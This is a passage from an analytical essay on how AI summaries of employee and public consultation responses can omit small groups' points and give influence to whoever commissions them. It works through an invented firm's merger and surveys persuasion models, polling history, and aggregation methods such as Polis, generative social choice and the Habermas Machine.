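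The comments would still count towards the summary for the whole firm, but the handover of faults would be easy to miss there, as one point among many and raised by 4% of employees. In a summary for the maintenance department, it would probably come first. A minimum number therefore tends to remove the summaries in which a small group's point would be most prominent.

Neither company says in its documentation that the minimum is meant to protect anonymity, and Workday mentions separate "visibility requirements" for responses. A minimum makes it harder to guess who wrote what, but doesn't always prevent it. Someone who is allowed to read summaries but not comments could request a summary of seven people's comments, then a second one that leaves out two of those people. Unless another setting prevents this, anything missing from the second summary probably came from those two.

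A minimum group size does not protect a writer whose comment identifies her. If a worker writes that her crew learned of the oil leak on a particular press only during the overlap between shifts, the plant manager can narrow the author down to eight people, and perhaps to one. SHRM reports that employees with a recognisable writing style may also avoid candid comments, and that Qualtrics uses a language model to restate comments in standard wording. Restating the worker's comment can hide her style, but removing the reference to the leak would make the comment vaguer and leave out what the board most needs to know.

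Another feature may help more. According to SHRM, Quantum Workplace lets human resources staff send a follow-up question to a commenter without learning who they are. The worker can then decide how much detail to give, and the board doesn't have to rely on a vague sentence that nobody can explain. But somebody has to notice the comment first.

### Candour towards AI analysis

Employees who expect software to analyse their comments might write either more frankly or less frankly. Many of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees kept quiet because they feared being labelled negatively or damaging a relationship, and they might write more freely if they believed no manager would see their words. Morrison and Milliken recommend anonymous channels for similar reasons.

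Experiments on electronic messages offer a little support. INFORMS's *Delivering Bad News by E-Mail Is More Accurate, Less Painful, Study Suggests* (1999) describes a study in which 117 students gave other students good or bad feedback on a CV in person, by phone or by email. They softened bad news less when they used a computer. But in the experiment with 309 people, the channel did not affect reluctance. Both could be right, because typing might make people blunter about a problem they have decided to mention without making them more willing to mention it. Both experiments involved messages to another person, so they are weak evidence about comments written for a model to summarise.

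AI analysis could also discourage people who already doubt that speaking up is worth the effort, as 10 of the 40 interviewees did. SHRM cites a Gartner survey of 3,500 employees in which only a third were confident that their company would act on their feedback. If the maintenance workers hear that a model will reduce 1,000 comments to a few paragraphs, they may not bother to explain which faults they mean. Others may write more carefully because they suspect, rightly or wrongly, that the software can identify them.

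A firm could test this by randomly assigning employees to two versions of a survey. It would tell one group that a named manager will read their comments, and the other that software will summarise their comments and no manager will see the originals. It would have to keep both promises. The firm would then compare how often and how specifically each group mentions a problem the firm already knows about.

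In practice, employees may not know whether a report's readers will see their comments or only an AI summary. Culture Amp's product lets administrators add AI summaries to reports they have already published and choose, for each report, whether readers also see the comments. A maintenance worker deciding whether to name the press with the oil leak may therefore have to guess who will read about it.

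## How control of the summary becomes influence over the decision

Controlling a summary gives someone influence only if the decision depends on the summary, the decision maker can't easily check it, and the two want different things. A supervisor who tells the plant manager only that "maintenance has reservations" leaves out a great deal, but he may gain nothing by it. If he and the manager want the same thing, a bad summary is a mistake that both would like to correct.

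### Three reasons for ordering a summary

Suppose the invented firm's board orders the summary itself because it wants to know what employees think of the merged shift. If the tool leaves out what they said about the handover of faults, the board may decide badly, but nobody gains from it. Decision makers probably control their own summaries less often than it seems. When a US agency analyses comments on its own proposed rule, for example, the official who writes the tool's instructions may be several ranks below the person who signs the rule.

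A decision maker may instead want the summary to help her defend a choice she has already made. If the chief executive has settled on the merger, the summary can change how employees, the union and the press react to her decision, but not the decision itself. In *The Perils of Polling*, the political scientist Benjamin Ginsberg quotes Bill Clinton's pollster Dick Morris as saying that the purpose of a poll is to reshape the argument for a programme, not the programme. Susan Herbst's history of American polling, *Numbered Voices*, likewise finds that figures on public opinion have served as a source of authority as well as information.

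People who want public support to justify a decision can also convince themselves that they have it. President Lyndon Johnson kept citing polls to friends, visitors and colleagues as evidence that the public supported the Vietnam War. Ginsberg thinks Johnson sincerely wanted to follow public opinion, and that the polls made it easier for him to believe he was doing so.

In the remaining case, an intermediary commissions the summary for someone else, as when the head of human resources reports to the board. She can use the summary to influence a decision that she has no right to make.

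### Formal and real authority

March and Simon's uncertainty absorption explains why the board lacks the evidence behind her conclusions. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why the board may sensibly follow those conclusions anyway. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, they distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

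In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers, but if only the subordinate succeeds, she follows the subordinate's recommendation, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

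Suppose the board looks into one matter in ten for itself, the head of human resources looks into nine in ten, and their favourite options coincide seven times in ten. Out of 100 decisions:

| What happens | Decisions |
|---|---|
| The board knows enough to choose for itself | 10 |
| The board follows her, and would have chosen the same | 57 |
| The board follows her, and would have chosen differently | 24 |
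| Neither knows enough, so nothing happens | 9 |

The board gets its favourite option 67 times, compared with 10 if it ignored her. Approving her proposals without investigation is therefore a good policy for the board, but it also lets her get her way in 24 decisions that a better-informed board would have made differently.

The head of human resources gains real authority when the board is overloaded or short of time. Aghion and Tirole point out that company directors who first look at the annual report when it arrives usually have to approve it. A board that receives the summary the evening before its meeting is in much the same position. AI could shift real authority either way. It helps her learn what employees think, but it would also help the board if the board could run its own analysis.

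Whether she would let the board inform itself depends on how far their aims differ. She gets her favourite option seven times in ten if the board informs itself, because that is how often it shares her favourite, and nine times in ten if it doesn't. She therefore does better by keeping the raw responses to herself. If their aims coincided 95% of the time, she would gain by handing the responses over. Her reluctance to share them is therefore some evidence that she and the board want different things, but it is weak, because she may just be protecting employees' confidentiality.

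### Persuading a board that knows the method

An intermediary can gain influence even when the reader knows exactly how she produces her summaries. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the result honestly to a judge. The same numbers apply to the firm.

Suppose the board approves a plan if it thinks staff are at least 50% likely to accept it. It knows from experience that staff accept 30 plans in 100. The head of human resources wants every plan approved. Without a summary, the board approves nothing, since 30% is below its threshold. With a fully accurate summary, it approves the 30 plans that staff accept.

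She can double that number. Before seeing any responses, she announces a rule: she will write "supportive" whenever staff accept a plan, and 3 times in 7 when they do not. Out of 100 plans, she will write "supportive" about the 30 that staff accept and 30 of the 70 that they reject. When the board reads "supportive", it calculates

P(staff accept | "supportive") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

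That is just enough, so the board approves 60 plans, half of them against the staff's wishes. The board understands the rule and why she chose it, but it has no better guess about any of the plans.

The rule works because she loses nothing by admitting that 40 plans are certain to be unpopular. Without a summary, the board would reject every plan anyway. The board's beliefs still have to average 30% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%), but her rule brings as many plans as possible up to the threshold.

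The board gains little from her reports. It makes the right decision on 70 plans, the 30 that staff accept and the 40 that she reports as unpopular. It would also have been right on 70 if it had rejected every plan without asking anyone.

A slightly generous definition of support could have the same effect as the "3 times in 7" rule, without her choosing plans at random. If she counts people who would accept a plan only on certain conditions as supporters, the label "supportive" might cover all 30 plans that staff accept and the 30 least unpopular of the rest.

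### What the model assumes

The result assumes that the board and the head of human resources start from the same estimate of 30%, that the board has no other source of information, and that she knows the board's threshold. In a version of the model with a judge who is particularly averse to losses, the economist Matthew Robertson finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates this aversion. If the firm's board requires 60%, the head of human resources wins no approvals with her rule of 3 in 7, because "supportive" raises the board's estimate only to 50%. If she knew the threshold, she could use 2 in 7 and win 50 approvals.

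She also gains only if the board would otherwise say no. If the board initially thought acceptance was 55% likely, it would approve every plan without a summary, and an informative summary could only lose her some approvals. She would then do best not to consult the staff.

The most demanding assumption is that the commissioner sticks to her rule for summarising the responses after she has seen them. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with examples such as medical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone if they want to publish in a major journal. She could do something similar with AI by publishing the instructions in advance and running them once. But AI also makes it easy to run 20 sets of instructions and keep the summary she likes best, in which case she hasn't committed to a rule.

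### Unknown methods and access to the responses

What happens without a known and binding rule depends on how much the board trusts her:

| What the board has | Plans approved out of 100 | Approved plans that staff reject | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| A summary written by a rule it knows | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| A summary that it wrongly believes is accurate, when she always writes "supportive" | 100 | 70 | 30 |
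| A summary that it ignores because she could write anything | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| All the raw responses, and time to read them | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Frechette's (2017) slides on a communication experiment sort such models by whether the reader can verify messages and whether the sender has bound herself to a rule. When neither holds, economists call the messages cheap talk. If a board knows that an intermediary wants every plan approved, it has no reason to listen to her cheap talk, so she benefits from announcing a method and keeping to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that she can gain no more from a rational reader through any other form of communication. A trusting reader is in more danger, as the third row of the table shows.

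*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses cases between these extremes, where a leader can sometimes replace a report with a message of her choice without the reader being able to tell. Suppose the firm's tool is perfectly accurate, but the board thinks there is an even chance that the head of human resources has rewritten its summary to read "supportive". A "supportive" summary would then raise the board's estimate to only 46% (0.3 / 0.65), and the board would approve nothing. She would lose the 30 approvals that an accurate summary would have won her, so she has an interest in making her summaries hard to alter.

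A board that knows the method avoids the worst outcome in the table, but it needs access to the responses to do better than it would with no summary. Even if it reads the responses behind only one in three of the "supportive" summaries, it catches 10 of the 30 misleading ones and makes 80 right decisions instead of 70. This assumes that reading the responses is enough to make the right decision, which is optimistic when they come from volunteers.

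Few managers make such calculations, and few boards apply probability theory to the papers they read. The model is most useful for showing that one person can steer another's decision while being honest about the method and saying nothing false.

### Ginsberg's argument about polling

The model treats respondents as a source of information for the board and says nothing about what they lose. Ginsberg dealt with that in *The Captive Public* (1986), where he argued that polling had moved control over the expression of opinion from citizens to the people who commission polls. A chapter of the book appeared in French as Ginsberg (2001), *Les sondages et la transformation de l'opinion publique*. It describes four changes:

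| Without polls | With polls | Consequence, according to Ginsberg |
|---|---|---|
| People take the trouble to speak up | The pollster goes to them and pays the cost | Indifferent people dilute the views of those who care |
| Strikes, marches and riots reveal opinion | Answers to questions reveal it | Officials can respond before discontent becomes disruptive |
| Leaders of unions and other groups speak for members | Pollsters question members individually | Officials can bypass the leaders |
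| People choose what to talk about | The sponsor chooses | Opinions become replies to someone else's concerns |

Ginsberg's best examples concern American unions. Union leaders strongly opposed President Nixon's controls on wages and prices, but polls suggested that Nixon was popular with their members and that most had no firm view of the policies. The administration concluded that it could safely ignore the leaders. In 1947, polls had encouraged members of Congress from heavily unionised areas to vote for the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted unions. Ginsberg accepts that the polls described workers' opinions more accurately than the leaders did, but he argues that workers lost influence as a result, because organised groups are the most effective way to make governments act on an opinion.

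To show how the choice of subjects matters, Ginsberg points to the Gallup poll of 1970. Only two of its 162 questions dealt with race relations, though there were about 40 violent racial incidents in the United States that year. He also describes a conservation agency whose projects in the South had provoked sabotage. The agency surveyed local opinion, found better ways of persuading people, and carried on with the projects. He concludes that polls mostly helped governments to manage public opinion, although the pioneers of polling had hoped that governments would follow it.

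### Replies from defenders of polling

In *The Citizen as Respondent*, Verba (1996) supports his case for random samples by comparing two groups who receive government benefits. In his data, people on AFDC, a welfare programme for poor families, were more than twice as likely as Social Security recipients to report serious trouble meeting basic needs. Yet three times as many Social Security recipients had been politically active about their programme. A survey can reveal needs that the poorer group lacked the means to express.

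Verba also welcomes the way polls bypass leaders, which Ginsberg regrets. His example is the National Rifle Association, since polls showed that even gun owners disagreed with it. Polls bypassed union leaders in the same way, so it is hard to object to one and approve of the other on principle. A better test is whether the leaders speak for their members, and a poll is one of the few ways to find out.

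Other defenders cite studies by Alan Monroe and by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who found that American policy often changed in the same direction as public opinion. Ginsberg replies that the same political forces may have shaped both. Campaigners against the estate tax used polls and publicity for years before Congress voted to end it in 2001. The tax affected only the richest 2%, but in one poll 77% of respondents believed it affected everybody. This is a good example of manufactured support, but one case doesn't show how often policy follows opinion for this reason.

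Verba and Ginsberg agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Verba concedes that whoever pays for a survey chooses its questions, and that this favours people with money. Ginsberg concedes that polls are more representative than the alternatives. Verba is more convincing about whose opinions get heard, and Ginsberg about who chooses the topics people are asked about.

### From polls to AI summaries

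Ginsberg's argument only partly applies to AI summaries. People who answer a consultation have chosen to speak, so the indifferent do not swamp them as they might in a poll. They can also write about whatever they like, but they have less control than poll respondents over how their answers are counted. A poll respondent picks an answer and the pollster counts it, whereas the commissioner's tool assigns each free-text response to a theme after it is written.

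Civil servants and managers were already summarising opinions before AI, so much of the influence that someone gains by commissioning an AI summary comes from these intermediaries rather than directly from citizens.

The argument applies best to groups. Suppose the 290 opponents of the merged shift let their union write to the firm for them. If the tool counts the union's letter as one response, the totals are 600 in favour, 110 undecided and one against. Measured support rises from 60% to 84% because the opponents sent one letter together instead of responding individually.

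Counting each member separately corrects the percentage but doesn't restore the influence members have as a group. A union can offer to accept the merger in return for a guarantee on pay, or warn of a strike. Its officials can also object publicly if the board misreads their letter. A theme count of "loss of pay: 250" gives the board nobody to negotiate with. People who sign a petition know that others have signed it, but employees who comment separately may never learn how many colleagues agree with them. The head of human resources does know how many agree, so she can plan for trouble before they have spoken to each other.

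However, respondents can gain from having their comments treated separately. A union's statement is itself a summary, and officials who care mainly about pay might leave out the 40 maintenance workers' point. That point could still reach the board through individual comments. The firm could give the board both views by reporting the theme counts and attaching the union's full letter, with the number of members it represents.

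### Effects on readers' decisions

A field experiment published in 2011 shows that a summary of opinion can change politicians' decisions. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave some state legislators in New Mexico polling results from their own districts, and these legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. The other legislators received no such results, so the experiment did not compare reading a summary with reading what constituents had written.

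*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. In the study, 44 American university students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring local workers before foreign ones. A language model predicted how much each interviewee would support a draft, and the students tried to raise the total predicted support. In the control condition, students saw only how the predicted support was distributed. The other students could also click on a person and hear 60 to 90 seconds of that person's experiences and reasons, taken from the interview.

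The students who could hear reasons reported understanding other perspectives better, and their policies acknowledged more viewpoints. This suggests that a board that sees only counts may write a less considerate policy than one that also hears why people object. But acknowledging a viewpoint is easier than changing a policy to suit it, and the students had a reason to mention everyone because their bonus depended on predicted support.

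Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar display in *AI and Collective Decisions* with 181 online workers, who were all shown decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored other people's views and experiences found the decisions more legitimate and trusted them more, but did not become consistently more willing to engage with the others. This is encouraging for a government that has listened to people and must still decide against some of them. However, people may accept a decision more readily after hearing others' views whether or not those views affected it, so a decision maker could also use such a display just to appear to have listened.

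In both experiments, a model selected the clips, so nobody read or heard all the original material. A test closer to the firm's situation would randomly give some managers the summary and others the raw responses, allow both groups the same reading time, and ask each manager to decide on the merger. If the managers who read the raw responses asked for a new way to report faults more often, the summary would have changed the decision as well as the reader's impression.

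### Rival summaries

The commissioner's influence depends on having the only summary, and AI makes it much easier for others to produce their own. In 1896, the Chicago Record spent more than $60,000 on a poll that included one in eight voters in 12 Midwestern states. Ginsberg thinks polls particularly helped conservative groups, because these groups could buy knowledge that working-class parties got from their own members. At the price the UK government reported for the Water Commission's responses, sorting the firm's 1,000 comments would cost about £5. Enríquez and colleagues note that the cost of running models at a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year. A union, a newspaper or a group of dissatisfied employees could afford its own summary. Geist and BetaKit have already produced rival readings of Canada's consultation.

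A rival summary can help even if it is also slanted. Suppose the union labels as "opposed" all 70 plans that staff reject and 10 of the 30 that they accept. The head of human resources still labels as "supportive" every plan that staff accept and 3 in 7 of those they reject. If the board knows both rules, it will approve only the 20 plans that she calls "supportive" and the union does not call "opposed". The two labels conflict on 40 plans, and the board rejects these because staff accept only 25% of them. It now makes 90 right decisions instead of 70, without reading any of the responses.

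The union may also know what to look for. Another model might leave out the handover of faults, as the first did, but a union representative who has talked to the maintenance crew can search the responses for it and show the board the 40 comments. The union then has some of the real authority that the head of human resources had when only she knew what the staff had written.

This argument is strong where outsiders can get the raw responses in time. But employees' comments are usually confidential, and if a union has to collect its own, that is still far more expensive than summarising them. Rival summaries also take time to read. A board with six of them may go back to the one it trusts most, which could well come from its own head of human resources, and a chief executive who wants protection from blame can quote whichever summary suits her.

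### Summaries that bind the commissioner

Publishing a summary can also constrain its commissioner. If the firm publishes that 250 employees expect to lose pay, the board can hardly claim later that nobody warned it, and the union can quote the figure in negotiations. Disclosure rules can strengthen this effect by requiring the commissioner to publish.

Polls that a leader cites to justify a policy can later constrain that leader. Johnson had used polls to show that the public supported the war, so he could not easily call them unreliable when a majority turned against his policy. Ginsberg writes that this shift in opinion weighed heavily in Johnson's decision not to seek another term.

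The constraint is strongest if the commissioner promises, before she knows the result, to publish it. If she can decide afterwards, she will be tempted to release the summaries that favour her plans and call the others internal working papers. Employees would then see mostly favourable summaries, each accurate, and could easily conclude that their colleagues supported nearly everything the firm proposed.

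## Aggregation methods that reserve a place for minority positions

A firm's promise to publish its summary does little for the 40 maintenance workers if the summary omits the handover of faults. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to combine opinions. Most of their methods protect large minorities that would be outvoted, but far fewer protect a reason given by only 4% of the workforce.

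### Asking the model to count first

Psychologists have found that people reason better about chances when they see counts ("10 out of 100 cases") than probabilities. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, tested whether counting also helps language models summarise opinions fairly. They prompt the model to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a summary that reflects those numbers. In some versions of the prompt, they also tell it to think step by step, be fair, or act as an unbiased person.

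Researchers had five models from OpenAI and Meta summarise 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were split evenly between two sides, and the rest were split three to one. The researchers judged a summary fairer the closer its balance of opinion was to that of the originals.

The gains were modest. The step-by-step version cut the share of GPT-4o-mini's review summaries that were unfair from 55% to 51%. The smallest model, a version of Llama 3.1, mostly got worse on reviews, and in one example it skipped the counting. Telling a model to "be fair" without asking it to count made almost no difference. These results follow the paper's text, which contradicts the caption of its results table on whether a plus sign marks an improvement.

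Under nearly every prompt, about two thirds of the tweet summaries counted as unfair. In the same proportion of tweet sets, one side outnumbered the other three to one, so the models may have given both sides roughly equal space every time, which would have given the majority less than its share. Another possible explanation is that the scoring software could not tell the two sides apart.

The fairest summaries came from a prompt that gave the model the true counts. This is useful for consultations because a tool such as Consult counts the themes before anyone starts writing. All five models tested are now old, and newer ones may count better without help.

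But somebody still has to choose what to count. If the head of human resources asks only how many employees favour the merger, oppose it or take no side, the summary will not separate the objection about the handover of faults from the other objections. Even if she knows to add a category for it, a proportional summary will give it only 4% of the space.

### Polis and agreement across groups

Polis is an online platform where anyone can submit a short statement and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then finds the few dimensions on which people differ most and groups those who voted alike, without needing a language model to interpret what they wrote.

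Polis can rank statements by what its developers call group-informed consensus. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes these as statements with a high estimated probability of approval both inside and outside any given group. For a statement *s* and groups numbered 1 to *G*, the score is

consensus(*s*) = *P*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) × *P*<sub>2</sub>(*s*) × … × *P*<sub>G</sub>(*s*), where *P*<sub>g</sub>(*s*) = (*A*<sub>g</sub> + 1) / (*N*<sub>g</sub> + 2).

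*A*<sub>g</sub> is the number of people in group *g* who agreed with the statement, and *N*<sub>g</sub> is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The extra 1 and 2 make the estimate cautious when few people have voted. If only two members of a group have voted on a statement and both agreed, the estimate is 0.75 instead of 1.

Suppose the invented firm uses Polis, and the software finds one group of 710 (the supporters and the undecided) and another of 290 (the opponents). Everybody votes on four statements:

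| Statement | Agreement among the 710 | Agreement among the 290 | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We need more information before the board decides" | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |
| "Nobody should lose pay" | 70% | 90% | 0.63 |
| "Crews need a fixed time to pass on machine faults" | 50% | 80% | 0.40 |
| "Merge the two shifts" | 85% | 0% | 0.003 |

A board that read only the top two statements would learn that employees want information and don't want anyone to lose pay, but not that they are split over the merger, which the board has to decide on. This is because the scoring is designed to give any statement that one group rejects a score near zero, however many people in the other group support it.

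The table also shows that Polis can gather wide support for a reason that few people think of themselves. Only 40 people thought of the handover without prompting, but once one of them submits it as a statement, hundreds of colleagues can agree with it. However, office staff who know nothing about the machines may pass, and a pass lowers the score. If only 10% of the larger group agreed, the score would fall to 0.08.

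Other systems rank statements by the lowest level of agreement in any group, as *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) does before a language model turns the top responses into policy clauses. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates can give a different ranking. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 50% in another has about the same product as one with 67% in both, but the second has a much higher minimum. Both formulas make it hard for a divisive statement to reach the top.

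*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found no sign in data from Polis that such rankings reward vague statements that everyone can interpret in their own way. More ambiguous statements did not attract more agreement across groups. In a separate analysis of statements written for small groups, highly ambiguous ones failed to win over opponents and made supporters less enthusiastic. Hiding a conflict therefore doesn't require vague wording, and all four statements in the firm's case are clear.

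Polis can also show the conflict, because its full report lists the statements that divide people. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public participation project, used such statements in its work on AI regulation. The software identified five opinion groups, and the organisers built a face-to-face discussion around the statements that divided them. The board could get the same benefit by asking for the bottom of the ranking as well as the top.

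The way Polis forms groups is a bigger limitation. The maintenance workers vote like the other opponents on most statements, so Polis would probably never put them in their own group, and its formula doesn't protect a minority within a group. Polis is still the most widely used of these methods. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and lists other platforms that have copied the method or put a new interface on it, including some in Brazil and Japan.

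### Generative social choice

Polis can only rank statements that participants have written. *Generative Social Choice*, the 2023 paper by Fish and colleagues, has a language model write new ones and select a short list, or slate. The statements on a slate may contradict one another, so the method has no need to hide a conflict. It depends on two kinds of query to the model:

- A discriminative query takes one person and one statement, and predicts how well the statement captures that person's view. For person *i* and statement *α*, the score is *u*<sub>i</sub>(*α*).
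- A generative query takes a set of people and a number *r*, and asks for the statement with the highest possible score from its *r*-th most satisfied person. In effect, the model looks for the statement that best suits some *r* of these people, and ignores the others.

For *n* respondents and *k* statements, the procedure has *k* rounds. In each round, a generative query finds a statement that suits *n*/*k* of the remaining people. The procedure adds this statement to the slate and uses discriminative queries to pick the *n*/*k* people it suits best. These people now have a statement, so the procedure removes them before the next round.

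Fish and colleagues proved that if the model answers every query perfectly, the slate satisfies their rule for groups of at least *n*/*k* people, which they call balanced justified representation. The rule first matches each person *i* with a statement *ω*(*i*) on the slate, so that every statement gets an equal share of the people. The slate satisfies the rule if some such matching leaves no group *S*, statement *α* and score *ϑ* for which all of the following hold:

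- |*S*| ≥ *n*/*k*, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement.
- *u*<sub>i</sub>(*α*) ≥ *ϑ* for everyone in *S*, so one statement would suit them all at least that well.
- *u*<sub>i</sub>(*ω*(*i*)) < *ϑ* for everyone in *S*, so each of them has a statement that suits them less well.

*α* can be any statement the language allows, including one nobody has written. But the last condition must hold for every member of a group, so the group has no complaint once one member is well matched.

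### The abortion pilot

In August 2024, the researchers asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion and had GPT-4o produce five statements. Three clearly favoured abortion rights and one was clearly against them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

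Of the 100 people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well". That is impressive for five statements on such a divisive subject, but a single prompt asking GPT-4o for five representative statements did nearly as well. With that prompt, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings and three chose a rating below "well". The procedure therefore seems to add only a little to what the model and the matching achieve.

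For each slate, the researchers also checked whether any group would have been better served by a statement from the other. The largest such group had five members for the new method's slate and nine for the single prompt's, both well short of the 20 needed to break the rule. This is reassuring, but the check compared each slate with only five alternatives, while the rule covers every possible statement.

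The pilot gave the model much more information than most consultations could. Participants spent a median of 26 minutes on their answers and also rated five example statements. GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. They might be much less accurate if the model had only a two-line comment about shifts. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, general-purpose models that saw only one written opinion per person predicted people's ratings poorly.

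### Why the guarantee misses the maintenance workers

With five statements, a group in the firm needs 200 members to meet the first condition, so a slate that never mentions machine faults can still satisfy the rule.

The procedure would probably produce such a slate. After four rounds on family time and pay, the maintenance workers would be among the 200 people left, most of whom have other concerns. Since *r* is also 200, the last query is for the statement that does most for the least satisfied of them. A model would probably write something like "employees need to know more about the effects of the merger". Everybody in the group could accept that statement, but the board would learn nothing about machines from it.

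Even with 25 statements, the maintenance workers would only just qualify. If one of them forgot to reply, there would be 39 of them among 999 respondents, which is below the threshold of 39.96. They would also lose their claim if one of them cared mainly about pay and no single statement suited all 40.

Large consultations also face a practical obstacle. Fish and colleagues showed that no procedure can guarantee the rule if each generative query covers only (*n*/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*) people. For a slate of five statements, that is 160 people in the firm but 8,000 in a consultation with 50,000 responses. If opinions vary in a reasonably orderly way, for example along a few dimensions, the model can work from random samples whose size does not depend on the number of respondents. But the sample size needed for the proof grows with the fourth power of *k*, so doubling the number of statements multiplies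 it by about 16.

### A budget of words

The 2025 follow-up, also called *Generative Social Choice*, does more for small groups. It replaces the fixed number of statements with a total budget of *B* words, which the procedure can divide among any number of statements. Among *n* participants, a group can claim a statement of *c* words if it has at least *c* × *n*/*B* members.

The maintenance workers could make their point in 13 words: "Crews report machine faults while shifts overlap; a merged shift has no overlap." A group of 40 among 1,000 employees is entitled to 13 words if the slate has 325. A slate of that length takes up less than a page, so a board might read it. The earlier method would have needed 25 statements, of any length, to give the group the same guarantee.

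The paper also calculates the effect of the model's mistakes. Suppose the model's statements win only 80% of the support that the best possible statement would, and it considers only statements up to 80% of the permitted length. A group must then be 1/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 1.56, times as large to have a guarantee. The maintenance workers would need 63 members, or the firm could extend the slate to 520 words. If the model also misjudges people's ratings by up to one point, the group may get a statement that suits it two points less well than it deserved.

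The researchers built a tool called PROSE on these principles and tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a Polis exercise in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its slates scored higher on average than those from four simpler methods, including a single prompt that asked for proportional representation. But GPT-4o both wrote the statements and, with a different prompt, supplied the scores, and no patients or residents rated the statements. By those scores, between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements the researchers sampled still revealed a breach of the rule.

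Of these methods with a formal guarantee, PROSE is the first that a government could apply to responses it already has, because it needs only people's comments. But it is slow, taking 31 to 65 minutes to process comments from at most 80 people, and the model had to read up to 25 million tokens (short pieces of text). Newer models are faster and cheaper, but someone would still have to show that the method works with thousands of respondents.

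### The Habermas Machine

A slate gives the decision maker several statements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a system they built at Google DeepMind that instead looks for one statement a whole group can endorse. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

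Participants meet online in groups of about five. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model writes candidate statements from these opinions, and a second predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting, and keeps the winner. It repeats this to produce several statements, which the participants then rank themselves. Each participant critiques the winning statement, the system writes revised statements in response, and the group votes again.

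In one experiment, 75 groups each compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had received some training and could earn a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. They also endorsed them more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for the statements' greater length. Outside judges rated the system's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view.

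When the system revised a statement using participants' critiques, they preferred the result to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it because they had put effort into the revision, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

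### How much weight dissent received

The researchers also estimated how much each person's opinion contributed to the winning statement by comparing numerical representations of the texts' meaning. According to the summary in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more than a proportional share of the weight.

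This is the best evidence from any of these methods that a losing side can affect the text, but it applies only to a particular kind of minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the study divided people by whether they agreed or disagreed with an initial question. The maintenance workers would count among the 290 opponents of the merger, so a statement that discussed only pay could still treat the opponents generously. The result is also an average over many groups, so it doesn't guarantee the same effect in any one of them.

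A minority position can get more space in the statement without gaining more influence on the group. Groups were less divided after using the system, and support for the majority position increased. The dissenters may have been persuaded by good arguments or content to see their objections in print. A decision maker who sees only the final statement cannot tell how much the group disagreed at the start.

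Group size also matters. If the firm split its 1,000 employees at random into 200 groups of five, about 37 groups would include a maintenance worker, who could object if the group's statement ignored machine faults. But the firm would then have 200 statements, and somebody would have to summarise them for the board.

### Criticism of the search for agreement

Some critics object to the aim itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching consensus, so a machine named after him that maximises endorsement may conflict with his theory. This is a fair point, but it matters less to a firm that just wants to know what its employees could accept. Palomo Hernández makes the more practical objection that the training data, the target and the voting rule each reflect somebody's choice about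 what deliberation is for.

Chooi and colleagues criticise the Schulze voting method because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. They imagine a model that produces 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, the method selects it.

One proposed rule is the proportional veto core. A group with a share *t* of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − *t* of the possible statements to it. The maintenance workers, at 4%, could block the insult because they would prefer the other 99% of statements. The 290 opponents, at 29%, could block any statement that they all ranked below more than 71% of the alternatives.

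The veto helps the maintenance workers much less when a statement leaves out machine faults. They could block such a statement only if they all preferred more than 96% of the candidates to it. Most candidates would probably leave out the faults too, in which case the workers could not block it. The veto protects small groups from the statements they find worst, but it does not ensure that the winning statement includes their reasons.

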